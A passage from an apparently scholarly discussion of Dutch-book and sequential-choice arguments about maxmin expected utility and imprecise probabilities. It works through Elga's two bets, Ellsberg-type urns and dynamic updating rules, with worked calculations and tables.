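Bradley concedes that an agent forced to take one side of every bet must obey the probability axioms or face a Dutch book. He replies that forced prices are poor evidence of belief. If someone made you use only the prices 0 and 1, you would have to price every event as certainly true or certainly false, even if you were certain of very little. That seems a good answer to anyone who wants to infer beliefs from prices, but it doesn't help an agent that must take a side, which is roughly the situation Farquhar feared for deployed systems.

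### Bets in combination

In a survey of Dutch-book arguments, Alan Hájek states the package principle that the value of a collection of bets equals the sum of the values of the bets in it. An MEU agent violates this principle because it values the two tickets at 0.3 and 0.5 separately but at 1 together.

The weaker assumption on the list, that bets acceptable singly are acceptable together, does hold for an MEU agent that starts with nothing. The worst case for a sum is never lower than the sum of the worst cases, so if $V(f) \ge 0$ and $V(g) \ge 0$, then $V(f+g) \ge 0$. It can fail once the agent has a position. The table gives the highest price at which the agent will buy one more ticket and the lowest at which it will sell one, depending on what it has already done:

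| Trades so far | Ticket on A: buy / sell | Ticket on not-A: buy / sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Sold one ticket on A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Sold one ticket on not-A | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

The gap between buying and selling prices disappears after a single sale. An agent that has sold a ticket on A does worst if A has probability 0.5, so it prices the next ticket as an expected utility maximiser with that probability would. If it sold the A ticket for 0.5, it will sell the not-A ticket for 0.5 rather than the 0.7 it would otherwise require, because the second sale cancels the risk of the first. The bookmaker pays 1 for the pair and makes no profit. If the agent sells the not-A ticket first, the prices are 0.7 and 0.3, which also add up to 1.

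The same table shows how the package assumption fails. After selling a ticket on A, the agent is willing to buy one back for 0.5 and also to sell a ticket on not-A for 0.5. Either trade removes its exposure to A. Doing both would leave it exposed to not-A instead, with a worst-case value 0.2 lower than before, so it won't accept both.

Hájek describes a different way in which bets can interact, where someone who needs a bus fare may find two small prizes nearly worthless separately but very useful together. This happens because the utility of money is nonlinear, so measuring payoffs in utility removes the effect. The MEU agent's interactions remain even when payoffs are measured in utility, because they come from the distribution that is worst for its whole position. Hájek also warns that utilities are usually defined through a theorem that already represents the agent as an expected utility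 maximiser, which would make a Dutch book argument redundant. Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework avoids that difficulty because it determines the agent's utilities from choices among lotteries with known odds, without giving A a single probability.

If the agent's prices didn't shift with its holdings, it could be led into a sure loss. Suppose it owns a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A, which together pay 1 for certain. If it valued each ticket alone, at 0.3 for A and 0.5 for not-A, it would sell the first for 0.35 and the second for 0.55. It would then have 0.9, a loss of 0.1 in every state. An agent that considers everything it owns refuses the first sale, because a not-A ticket plus 0.35 has a worst-case expected value of only 0.85.

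### Why voluntary trades can't end in a sure loss

The protection is general. Suppose there are finitely many states, the credal set $C$ stays fixed, and the agent learns nothing between trades. It starts with a position $X_0$, and after its $k$-th trade it holds $X_k$. It may refuse any offer, and it accepts one only if the whole of its new position is worth more than the whole of its old one:

$$V(X_0) < V(X_1) < \dots < V(X_n).$$

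Now suppose the trades had left it worse off in every state, by at least some amount $\varepsilon > 0$. Then for every distribution $P$ in $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X_n] \le \mathbb{E}_P[X_0] - \varepsilon.$$

Choose the $P$ that gives $X_0$ its lowest expected value. Under this $P$, the right-hand side is $V(X_0) - \varepsilon$, and $V(X_n)$ can't be higher than the left-hand side, so

$$V(X_n) \le V(X_0) - \varepsilon,$$

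which contradicts the chain of inequalities. No sequence of such trades can therefore produce a sure loss.

The argument also covers the standard money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a small fee for each swap until it is back where it began. A maxmin chooser can't have such cyclic preferences, because it ranks positions by the number $V$ gives each one. It also can't end up with a position that has a lower expected value than its starting position under every distribution in $C$. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, MEU always rejects an option if another has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The final position can still be worse than the first under some of the distributions, and one of those may be the true one.

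It matters that each trade strictly raises $V$. In Ellsberg's urn, a ticket on black has a worst-case value of 0, so an agent willing to make trades that leave $V$ unchanged would give the ticket away for nothing. It would then lose 1 if the ball is black and gain nothing otherwise. Hájek calls this a semi-Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose money but can at best break even. An expected utility maximiser would give the ticket away only if it were sure that the ball isn't black, whereas for an MEU agent it is enough that one distribution in the credal set gives black a probability of 0.

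This result does not count much in favour of MEU, because the proof assumes only that the agent ranks whole positions by a number that falls whenever every payoff falls by a fixed amount. It applies equally to an agent that ranks positions by their best expected value over $C$, which is not a cautious rule. The proof also compares the final position only with the starting one, not with others the agent could have reached. If the agent learns something between trades, $V$ may change, in which case the inequalities no longer form a chain.

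### Strategic odds and hedges

The argument so far assumes that the bookmaker's game is a fair way to find out what an agent believes. The economists Kim Border and Uzi Segal deny this, because someone who posts odds for customers will choose them with the customers' behaviour in mind. In *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability*, Border and Segal (1994) point out that the odds posted in the equilibrium of the game between oddsmaker and bettors may depart from conditional probability, even though the oddsmaker can then suffer a sure loss. In *Coherent Odds and Subjective Probability*, Border and Segal (1997) go further and argue that the rates strategic people announce are prices for simple lottery tickets and that it is wrong to read them as probabilities.

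Everyday bookmaking gives some support to this. The football prices that added up to 1.087 are what customers pay for tickets, and nobody would conclude from them that the bookmaker thinks the three results have a total probability of 1.087. But the point applies equally to an expected utility maximiser, so it weakens the step from prices to beliefs without giving MEU any special protection.

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch Books*, restate de Finetti's principle as a condition on one person's preferences at one time, with no opponent and no sequence of moves. They then weaken it to apply only to comonotonic gambles, meaning gambles that never rank two states in opposite orders. A ticket on "hot" and a ticket on "mild or hot" are comonotonic, since neither pays less as the temperature rises. Tickets on A and not-A are not comonotonic, so the weakened condition does not cover the Dutch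 book against prices of 0.3 and 0.5.

Diecidue and Wakker had already shown in *Comonotonic Book-Making with Nonadditive Probabilities* (2000) that the weaker principle permits decision weights that don't add up to 1. For example, A could have a weight of 0.3 and not-A a weight of 0.5. A gamble that pays 3 if A is true and 1 otherwise is equivalent to a sure 1 plus two tickets that each pay 1 if A is true, so it is worth 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. With the payoffs swapped, the gamble is worth 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. These are the worst-case expected values over the credal set.

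With more than two states, MEU doesn't always satisfy even the comonotonic version. Suppose a credal set contains two forecasts and all mixtures of them:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot | Value of "hot" | Value of "mild or hot" | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Worst case | | | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

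The two tickets are comonotonic, but they are worth 0.8 in total when valued separately and 1.0 as a pair, because a different forecast is worst for each. Someone who could trade in both directions at these values would buy the tickets singly for 0.8, sell them back as a pair for 1.0 and keep 0.2. Fitting MEU therefore requires a still narrower principle. *Coherence without Additivity* (Diecidue and Maccheroni, 2002) excludes Dutch books only among affinely related gambles, where one gamble is a positive multiple of another plus a constant. The same distribution is worst for both such gambles, so their values add up. Excluding only these Dutch books leads to minimum expectations over a set of probabilities, which is MEU.

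*Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2025) bears on whether these restrictions are reasonable or just remove the awkward cases. It adopts the opposite restriction to comonotonicity, applying de Finetti's principle only to gambles that never rank two states in the same order, so that one tends to pay when the other doesn't. Even this restricted principle forces the agent to have ordinary probabilities.

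The proof by Principi and colleagues begins with a gamble $f$ and its negative $-f$, which move in opposite directions and sum to 0. If values add for such pairs, then $V(f) + V(-f) = 0$, so the buying price equals the selling price. But for the ticket on A, $V(f) = 0.3$ and $V(-f) = -0.5$, which sum to $-0.2$, so the MEU agent already departs from de Finetti at this first step. Principi and colleagues think their result makes the Bayesian approach easier to defend, since its supporters now have to justify adding values only for hedges. It also means that a critic only has to show that adding values is unreasonable for hedges.

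Diecidue and Wakker's theorem shows that an agent can value a hedge at more than the sum of its parts and still satisfy a definite consistency condition. It doesn't settle whether an agent may value the hedge that way. The reason for doing so must come from elsewhere, presumably from the fact that holding both tickets makes the unknown probability irrelevant. That seems a decent reason to someone who cares about not knowing the odds, but a convinced Bayesian will think that such a person shouldn't care.

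### Sure gains and the charge of irrationality

Even for an agent with two-sided prices, the possibility of a sure loss does not by itself show irrationality. Suppose an agent will both buy and sell the two tickets at 0.3 and 0.5. If a stranger buys both for 0.8, the agent is certain to lose 0.2, but if a stranger sells it both for 0.8, it is certain to gain 0.2. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a Czech book, as Bradley reports, and any two-sided prices that allow a Dutch book also allow a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss were enough to make the agent irrational, the possibility of a sure gain ought to count just as strongly in its favour, as an advantage that agents with proper probabilities would lack.

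A defender of de Finetti's argument could repair it by saying that the agent should keep buying at 0.3 and 0.5 but stop selling at those prices, which would avoid the loss without giving up the gain. This seems right, and it is what an MEU agent does. The repaired argument therefore supports having separate buying and selling prices at least as much as it supports having a single probability.

Another repair goes back to Frank Ramsey, who thought that a Dutch book reveals inconsistency. In Hájek's modern version, the sure loss only illustrates that an agent values the same thing in two different ways. An MEU agent isn't inconsistent in this sense, because it values the pair of tickets at 1 whether they are described as a pair of tickets or as a guaranteed payment. To call it inconsistent, one must again assume the package principle, which says that the value of a pair must equal the sum of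 the values of its parts.

Static Dutch-book arguments therefore catch some users of worst-case values but not MEU as such. An operator who posts those values as two-sided prices is open to a sure loss, an agent that must take one side of every bet can be, and so can one that judges each swap without looking at what else it holds. An agent that can refuse offers and values its whole position is not, at least while it learns nothing new. Peharz's claim that any agent without a single probability distribution will accept some Dutch book is false of that agent. (Avoiding sure losses isn't everything, of course. Hájek remarks that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to take a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.)

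Ramsey also complained that an inconsistent agent's choices would depend on how the options were offered, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. Suppose a stranger sells tickets on A for 0.40 and tickets on not-A for 0.55. The pair costs 0.95 and returns 1. An MEU agent buys the pair if it is offered as a bundle, and Bradley points out that Dominance requires this. The agent refuses either ticket offered alone, because the worst-case expected values are only 0.3 and 0.5. Adam Elga based an argument against imprecise probabilities on an agent that turns down two such bets offered in sequence.

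## Turning down a sure gain: Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on a proposition H, say that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. A stranger offers the agent bet A, waits for an answer, and then offers bet B. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. Between the two offers, it neither learns anything about H nor changes its mind about it. Its utility is linear in money.

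An agent that takes both bets wins 15 on one and loses 10 on the other, so it gains 5 for certain. Elga doesn't think it has to take both, since an agent that is nearly sure of H can expect to gain more from bet B alone. His premise is that a rational agent will take at least one, because it can see in advance that refusing both leaves it 5 worse off in every state than taking both.

An agent with a single probability $p$ for H always passes this test, because it values bet A at $15 - 25p$ and bet B at $25p - 10$. These values add up to 5 whatever $p$ is, so at least one bet is worth 2.5 or more.

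Elga argues that perfectly rational agents have exact probabilities, even when their evidence is thin. Others hold that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities. If a stranger has pulled a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems odd to insist on an exact probability that toothpaste comes next. Elga's objection is that there is no acceptable rule for how an agent with such a range should act.

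### Judging each bet alone

Suppose the credal set contains every probability of H from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent can end up in four positions:

| | H true | H false | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bet A's expected payoff is lowest when H has probability 0.8, where it is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5. Bet B's is lowest when H has probability 0.1, where it is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.5. An agent that compares each bet with doing nothing therefore refuses both. Because it uses a different probability of H for each bet, its values for them add up to −12.5, although together the bets pay 5 whether or not H is true.

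Rejecting both bets is a dominated choice but not a sure loss. The agent ends with what it had at the start, so nobody has made money from it. The earlier proof that voluntary trades can't end in a sure loss still holds, because it doesn't imply that the agent will accept every sure gain.

### Looking ahead

In the original paper, Elga listed MEU among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. But an MEU agent in his example knows that bet B is coming, and it can work out what it will do then:

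- If it has taken A, refusing B leaves it with A alone, which is worth −5. Taking B as well raises the worst case to 5, so it will take B.
- If it has refused A, taking B is worth −7.5 and refusing it is worth 0, so it will refuse B.

When the stranger offers A, the agent is therefore choosing between both bets and neither. It takes A and then B. Taking B requires no willpower, because the agent wants B once it holds A.

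Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts this argument and says that MEU escapes his criticism. He credits Teddy Seidenfeld, who had pressed the point in a long email correspondence, and a manuscript by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. (He adds that MEU has other surprising consequences, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.)

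Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that an MEU agent takes at least one of the bets whatever its credal set, not only when the set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Let $a$ be the lowest probability of H in the set. If $a$ is above 0.4, bet B has a positive expected value even in the worst case, so an agent that refused A will take B. If $a$ is 0.4 or less, the worst case after refusing A is 0 at best. The worst case after taking A is at least 5, because the agent can always add B, so it takes A.

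### Rules that leave bets optional

Elga's argument also works against more permissive rules. The best known is Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, which permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Bet A is worth taking if H has probability 0.1 and worth refusing if H has probability 0.8, so the rule permits taking or refusing it. The same is true of bet B, so the rule permits refusing both. Levi knew that his rule had such consequences and accepted them.

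Mahtani (2016) runs the same calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* and shows that looking ahead doesn't help here. Whatever the agent did about A, taking B has higher expected utility than refusing it under some distributions and lower under others. The agent therefore can't work out whether it will take B, so it can't reduce its choice to both bets or neither.

Chandler proves that an agent following E-admissibility can still refuse both bets. Suppose, with the present interval, that the agent thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever it does about A. If H has probability 0.8, refusing A has an expected value of 5 and taking A has an expected value of 0, so the agent may refuse A. When the stranger offers B, the agent may refuse that too, because B has a negative expected value if H has probability 0.1.

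Defenders of imprecise probabilities have attacked several parts of Elga's argument. Chandler questions the premise that a rational agent takes at least one bet. Elga admits he has no further argument for it and invites readers to imagine someone refusing both. Chandler points out that the premise doesn't follow from the usual ban on dominated options, because the agent never chooses directly between "both" and "neither". It chooses whether to take A and then, separately, whether to take B. Chandler would at most accept a weaker premise, limited to agents that remember their choices and are certain they will choose rationally later. MEU satisfies this weaker premise but E-admissibility doesn't, so the reply does little to defend the permissive rules.

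Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. According to Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2018), they hold that an acceptable rule may permit an agent to do worse for certain but must never oblige it to. They also think that Elga's argument would prove too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they point out that the same reasoning would show that there are no incommensurable goods (goods that a person can't rank against each other). Someone who can't rank a mountain holiday against a seaside holiday might swap the mountain holiday and a €50 voucher for the seaside holiday, and then swap that for the mountain holiday without the voucher. Each swap seems permissible, yet the person has lost the €50 voucher. Few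 people would conclude that everyone must have an exact exchange rate between the two holidays.

The comparison is a good reason not to infer directly from a dominated choice that an agent needs exact probabilities. But the agent in Elga's example knows everything it needs to avoid the mistake, and a rule that gives no guidance in that situation seems incomplete.

### Elga's objections to the repairs

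Someone could complete a permissive rule by making the agent's answer to B depend on its answer to A. Elga considers several ways of doing this. (He also considers betting as if H had the probability at the midpoint of the interval, which he thinks removes the point of having an interval.)

One proposal is that acting narrows the credal set. An agent that refuses A discards from the set every probability of H below 0.6, and then it has to take B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's opinion without new evidence. Under this proposal, if you couldn't decide between a rain poncho and a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make you confident of rain.

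Other proposals keep the credal set unchanged and require the agent to follow a plan, or to avoid certain sequences of choices. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, the stranger offers her B after she has refused A. In another, the stranger offers only B. Her beliefs about H are the same in both situations, and so are the payoffs from taking or refusing B. Elga concludes that rationality can't forbid her to refuse B in one situation and permit it in the other. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

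Under MEU, Sally should refuse B in both situations. She should accept it only if she has taken A, and then her position is different. Mahtani defends this by arguing that B is risky alone but safe alongside A. A Bayesian could answer that holding A makes no difference to what B adds, which is 15 if H is true and −10 otherwise. The disagreement is again about whether an agent may value bets that hedge each other at more than the sum of their separate values.

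Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a permissive rule that also handles the Sally case. Elga's objection rules out letting past choices govern the agent's answer to B, but the agent can still consider B when it answers A. If it takes A, it ends up with either both bets or A alone, and each is best under some distribution in the set. If it refuses A, it may end up with neither bet, which isn't best under any of them. Sud's rule therefore requires the agent to take A and leaves B optional. Sud concedes that the rule fails in more elaborate cases. Bradley mentions one where every opening choice could lead to a sequence that no distribution favours.

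Bradley has a different objection to Sud's rule, and it also applies to rules proposed by Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard. All three prevent an agent from refusing both bets by requiring, in one way or another, that a series of choices be best under a single distribution. No distribution favours Ellsberg's pattern of choices, so these rules can't account for it when the Ellsberg bets are offered one after the other, even on separate draws from the urn. This is awkward because Ellsberg's pattern was one of the main reasons for using credal sets. MEU rules out refusing both bets and can account for Ellsberg's pattern, but Bradley dislikes it for other reasons. One is that it ranks every pair of options and so never lets an agent suspend judgment.

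Mahtani attacks the look-ahead defence of MEU. People with imprecise probabilities tend to bet on a whim. Someone who would pay 0.50 for a ticket on rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might refuse the same offer five minutes later. Such a person can't predict how they will respond to B, so they can't start the backward calculation. Mahtani doesn't side with Elga either, because his view implies that everyone who wavers like this is irrational. She thinks the planning and sequence rules are still serious contenders, if their defenders can answer the Sally case.

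This seems like a strong objection to MEU as an account of how people avoid refusing both bets. It is weaker against software that computes worst-case values from a fixed credal set, because anyone can run the calculation in advance and see what the software will do, except when options tie.

### Answering without memory

To collect the sure 5, an MEU agent with the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 must expect bet B when it decides about bet A, and it must count A among its holdings when it decides about B. If either condition fails, it refuses both bets.

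Suppose the agent has a good memory but no warning about B. It refuses A, which is worth −5 alone, and later refuses B, which is worth −7.5 alone. The agent is hard to blame, because it had no reason to expect B when it refused A, and the sure gain was no longer available by the time B arrived.

Now suppose the agent knows about both offers but will judge B as if it held nothing. It will then refuse B whether or not it takes A, so taking A would leave it with A alone, and refusing A is the better choice. Chandler's proof therefore assumes that the agent will remember its answer to A and is certain that it will.

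The warning doesn't have to be certain. If the stranger will offer B with probability $q$, whether or not H is true, then taking A has a worst-case expected value of

$$5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5,$$

so the agent takes A if $q$ is above 1/2. If its credal set also contains lower values of $q$, it refuses.

A system that answers each query separately, with no record of earlier ones, is in the same position as the agent that forgets. If it computes a worst-case value for each offer alone, it turns down a sure gain of 5 every time someone offers it this pair of bets. As long as it only accepts or refuses new bets, missed gains are the only harm, because the sum of bets that each have a worst-case expected value of at least 0 also has a worst-case expected value of at least 0.

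The owner can do even worse by asking the system about bets the owner already holds. Judging each bet alone can then produce a sure loss, as it did for the agent that sold its two tickets separately for 0.9. An owner who holds both A and B and follows the system's advice would pay 4 to get out of A and 7 to get out of B, and end up with −11 instead of 5.

A system that uses one probability for H doesn't need a memory to avoid these mistakes. At any single probability, the expected values of the two bets add up to 5, so at least one is positive and the system takes it, even if it has forgotten the other. But it must give the same probability both times. A model that gives H a probability of 0.7 when asked about A, and 0.3 when asked about B in different words, will refuse both.

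If a system does use worst-case values, the memory can be kept outside it. The user can list current holdings and expected offers in each query, or the operator can work out the best responses to a whole series of offers in advance. Either is enough for Elga's two bets, where the agent learns nothing about H between the offers.

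## A dominated choice when information arrives

Looking ahead is enough for Elga's two bets because the agent's view of H stays the same throughout. If an MEU agent learns something between two decisions, its ranking of the remaining options can reverse, even if it knew in advance what it might learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn example to show that an agent that doesn't anticipate this reversal can pay a fee for nothing. They conclude that Ellsberg's pattern of choices is a mistake.

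### The urn

An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution that gives black a probability of 1/3 and red anything from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four gambles on its colour:

| Gamble | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
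| $f_1$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| $f_4$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20/3 |

An MEU agent prefers $f_1$ to $f_2$ and $f_4$ to $f_3$, which is Ellsberg's pattern. $f_4$ is attractive because it pays on exactly 80 balls, however many of them are red.

Suppose the agent now learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates prior by prior. A distribution that gave red a probability of $r$ now gives black a probability of

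$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + r},$$

which is 1 if $r = 0$ and 1/3 if $r = 2/3$. With yellow ruled out, $f_3$ is just a bet on black, and its lowest expected value is 10 × 1/3 = 10/3. Similarly, $f_4$ is just a bet on red, and its lowest expected value is 0, because there may be no red balls. The agent that preferred $f_4$ before the draw now prefers $f_3$.

The reversal happens because $f_4$ was a hedge. Fewer red balls means more yellow ones, so $f_4$ gains on one colour whatever it loses on the other. The news rules out yellow and leaves the agent with an unhedged bet on red. Prior-by-prior updating also ignores how well each distribution predicted the news. "Not yellow" had a probability of only 1/3 if there were no red balls, and was certain if there were 80. A Bayesian who was unsure of $r$ would therefore shift towards higher values. The MEU agent, however, keeps the no-red distribution in its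 set and uses it to value the bet on red.

### Paying a fee for nothing

Now suppose the agent can either take $f_3$ for free or pay a small fee $\varepsilon$ to enter a game. In the game, it first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 10. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 10 on black and one that pays 10 on red.

A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best now, without checking whether it will later want to carry it out. Here the best plan is to pay the fee and bet on red, which yields $f_4 - \varepsilon$ and has a worst-case value of $20/3 - \varepsilon$. So the agent pays. If the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black instead. It ends up with $f_3 - \varepsilon$, although it could have had $f_3$ without paying the fee.

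The fee needn't be small. The naive chooser enters whenever $20/3 - \varepsilon$ is more than 10/3, so it will pay any fee below 10/3, a third of the prize, for a gamble it could have had for free.

This is a dominated choice rather than a sure loss, since $f_3 - \varepsilon$ still makes money if the ball is black or yellow. But the same reversal produces a sure loss if the agent owns $f_3$ at the start. It pays $\varepsilon$ to swap $f_3$ for $f_4$, then swaps back if the ball isn't yellow. If the ball is yellow, both gambles pay 10, so its trades add up to $-\varepsilon$ whatever the colour. The earlier proof that voluntary trades can't end in a sure loss doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the agent learns nothing between trades.

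An agent that trades only by Walley's rule would not make the first swap. Exchanging $f_3$ for $f_4$ changes the payoff by −10 on black, 10 on red and 0 on yellow, and the expected change can be as low as −10/3. Walley's theory leaves $f_3$ and $f_4$ unranked, so the agent keeps $f_3$. An MEU agent does rank them, and acting on that ranking leads it to the dominated choice.

### Other ways of updating

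One possible response is to replace prior-by-prior updating with another rule, such as maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability. Here that leaves the distribution with 80 red balls, which makes red twice as likely as black once yellow is ruled out. The agent then bets on red as planned and gets what it paid the fee for.

But the reversal has only moved to the other pair of gambles, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which pay nothing on yellow. Before the draw, an agent choosing between them prefers $f_1$, the bet on black. After it learns "not yellow", maximum-likelihood updating makes it prefer $f_2$, the bet on red.

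Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this happens with any updating rule they call fact-based, where the agent's ranking after an event depends only on the event and the payoffs still possible. If the ball isn't yellow, $f_1$ pays the same as $f_3$, and $f_2$ pays the same as $f_4$. A fact-based rule must then rank $f_1$ against $f_2$ in the same way as $f_3$ against $f_4$. Before the news, an agent with Ellsberg's preferences ranks the two pairs in opposite ways, so one ranking has to change. The argument applies to any theory that ranks every pair of gambles and allows Ellsberg's pattern, whether or not the theory uses credal sets or minimums.

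Al-Najjar and Weinstein take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained the decision without adding any new information about the world. They expect anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices to be embarrassed and revise them after seeing their consequences.

### Two out of three

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results reflect basic trade-offs that come with ambiguity. He agrees that naive choice is irrational, precisely because it can lead to a dominated result. In his view, though, the rest of the critique mostly expresses a preference among three things that a theorist might want:

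- unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, so that a theory can describe any agent with Ellsberg's preferences;
- consequentialism, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen;
- dynamic consistency, which means that the agent still wants to carry out its original plan when the time comes.

No agent can have all three in full. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle combined with the usual way of updating. Under the sure-thing principle, if two gambles pay the same on some event, the size of the shared payoff shouldn't affect how an agent ranks them. Ellsberg's pattern violates this, since the pairs $f_1, f_2$ and $f_3, f_4$ differ only in whether both gambles pay 0 or 10 on yellow.

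Al-Najjar and Weinstein keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, so they must reject Ellsberg's preferences, which they regard as a mistake. A less drastic option restricts attitudes to ambiguity by allowing only "rectangular" credal sets, which are built so that no reversal occurs in the given decision tree. Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency, and the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism.

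### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated chooser has the same preferences as a naive one, including the reversal, but it predicts them. It works backwards through the tree and sees that if it pays the fee and the ball isn't yellow, it will want to bet on black and will be free to do so. Paying therefore leads to $f_3 - \varepsilon$, while not paying leads to $f_3$, so the agent doesn't pay. Siniscalchi cites the economist Robert Strotz, who described this in the 1950s as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

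Sophistication has a cost. The plan of paying the fee and betting on red was worth $20/3 - \varepsilon$, and the agent can't have it, because it doesn't trust itself to follow through. It settles for 10/3. If a broker offered to place the bet on red for it irrevocably, before the news, the agent would pay up to 10/3 for the service. (For the same reason, it may turn down free information.)

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that no rational agent would pay to restrict its own later choices in this way. They compare the agent with a smoker who flushes away the cigarettes. The smoker has a physical craving that reasoning can't remove, but the MEU agent is only guarding against its own way of thinking about the urn, which it could change.

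Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had that opportunity, because it could have discarded its decision rule if it disliked the choices the rule recommended. He concludes that a theorist should study only the preferences that remain after the agent has reflected on them. He also denies that the preferences contradict each other. The agent prefers being committed to red over being committed to black before the draw, and prefers choosing black over choosing red after the news. These preferences have different objects, and dynamic consistency is the substantive assumption that they always agree.

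Siniscalchi seems to have the stronger argument here, at least on the narrow point. The advice to "think differently" is more demanding than it sounds. No other fact-based updating rule would help, so the agent would have to give up either Ellsberg's pattern or fact-based updating. An agent that has reflected on its reasons for wanting a hedge may see no reason to give up either. Still, it loses something by keeping both, possibly as much as the broker's service is worth.

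### Updating to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, propose updating beliefs in a way that preserves the agent's plan. When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in its credal set. These are chosen so that the planned option is still at least as good as any other feasible option that gives the same outcomes outside the event.

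In the urn, the agent planned to bet on red. After "not yellow", a distribution that gave red a probability of $r$ gives it $r/(1/3 + r)$. The bet on black has a worst case of 10/3. For the bet on red to do as well, every distribution that the agent keeps must give red at least 1/3 after the news, so

$$\frac{r}{1/3 + r} \ge \frac{1}{3}, \quad \text{which means} \quad r \ge \frac{1}{6}.$$

Al-Najjar and Weinstein therefore illustrate the method by dropping every distribution that gave red less than 1/6. The two bets are then tied, and dropping slightly more distributions makes red strictly better. The agent pays the fee, bets on red if the ball isn't yellow, and ends up with $f_4 - \varepsilon$, as intended.

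Hanany and Klibanoff's own rule discards more, because they allow the agent to randomise. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the two colours has an expected payoff of 5 whatever the urn holds, which is more than 10/3. To stop the agent from choosing the coin toss, the rule has to drop every distribution that gave red less than 1/3. An agent that had planned to bet on black would drop every distribution that gave red more than 1/3.

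Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't always avoid this dependence on plans by finding one updated set that suits both. In their version of the urn, with prizes of 1 and a narrower credal set, treating black and red as equally likely would be just enough to support either plan. But if the agent can also take a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red, it will keep to a plan to bet on black only if black's probability is at least 19/36. It will keep to a plan to bet on red only if red's probability is at least 19/36, so no distribution supports both plans.

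There can also be no way of updating that makes the agent still strictly prefer its plan after the information arrives. In another of their examples, the agent can choose any mixture of two bets, one paying 1 on black and 2 on red, the other paying 3 on black and 0 on red. Both pay 1 on yellow. Before the draw, the agent strictly prefers the even mixture, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red, to every other option. Let $\beta$ be the lowest probability it gives black after learning "not yellow". The even mixture is then worth $1 + \beta$. If $\beta$ is below 1/2, the agent prefers a different mixture that pays 1.5 on both colours. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, it prefers the bet that pays 3 on black. If $\beta$ is exactly 1/2, it is indifferent between all three.

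Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the method is circular. Updated beliefs are supposed to help an agent decide what to do, but here the agent has to know what it decided before it can update. The method amounts to forming the best plan and sticking to it, with the beliefs used only to justify the plan afterwards. It can also take more work, because the agent has to plan for every branch of the tree at the start, whereas a Bayesian can wait and work out the best action for the situation that actually arises. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) accept that updating is more complicated when it depends on the plan or the available options, and they provide algorithms that handle this.

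### The sunk-cost example

The dependence on plans looks worse in a variant of the urn. The agent can first invest $S$, which raises its payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 10, whether or not it invested.

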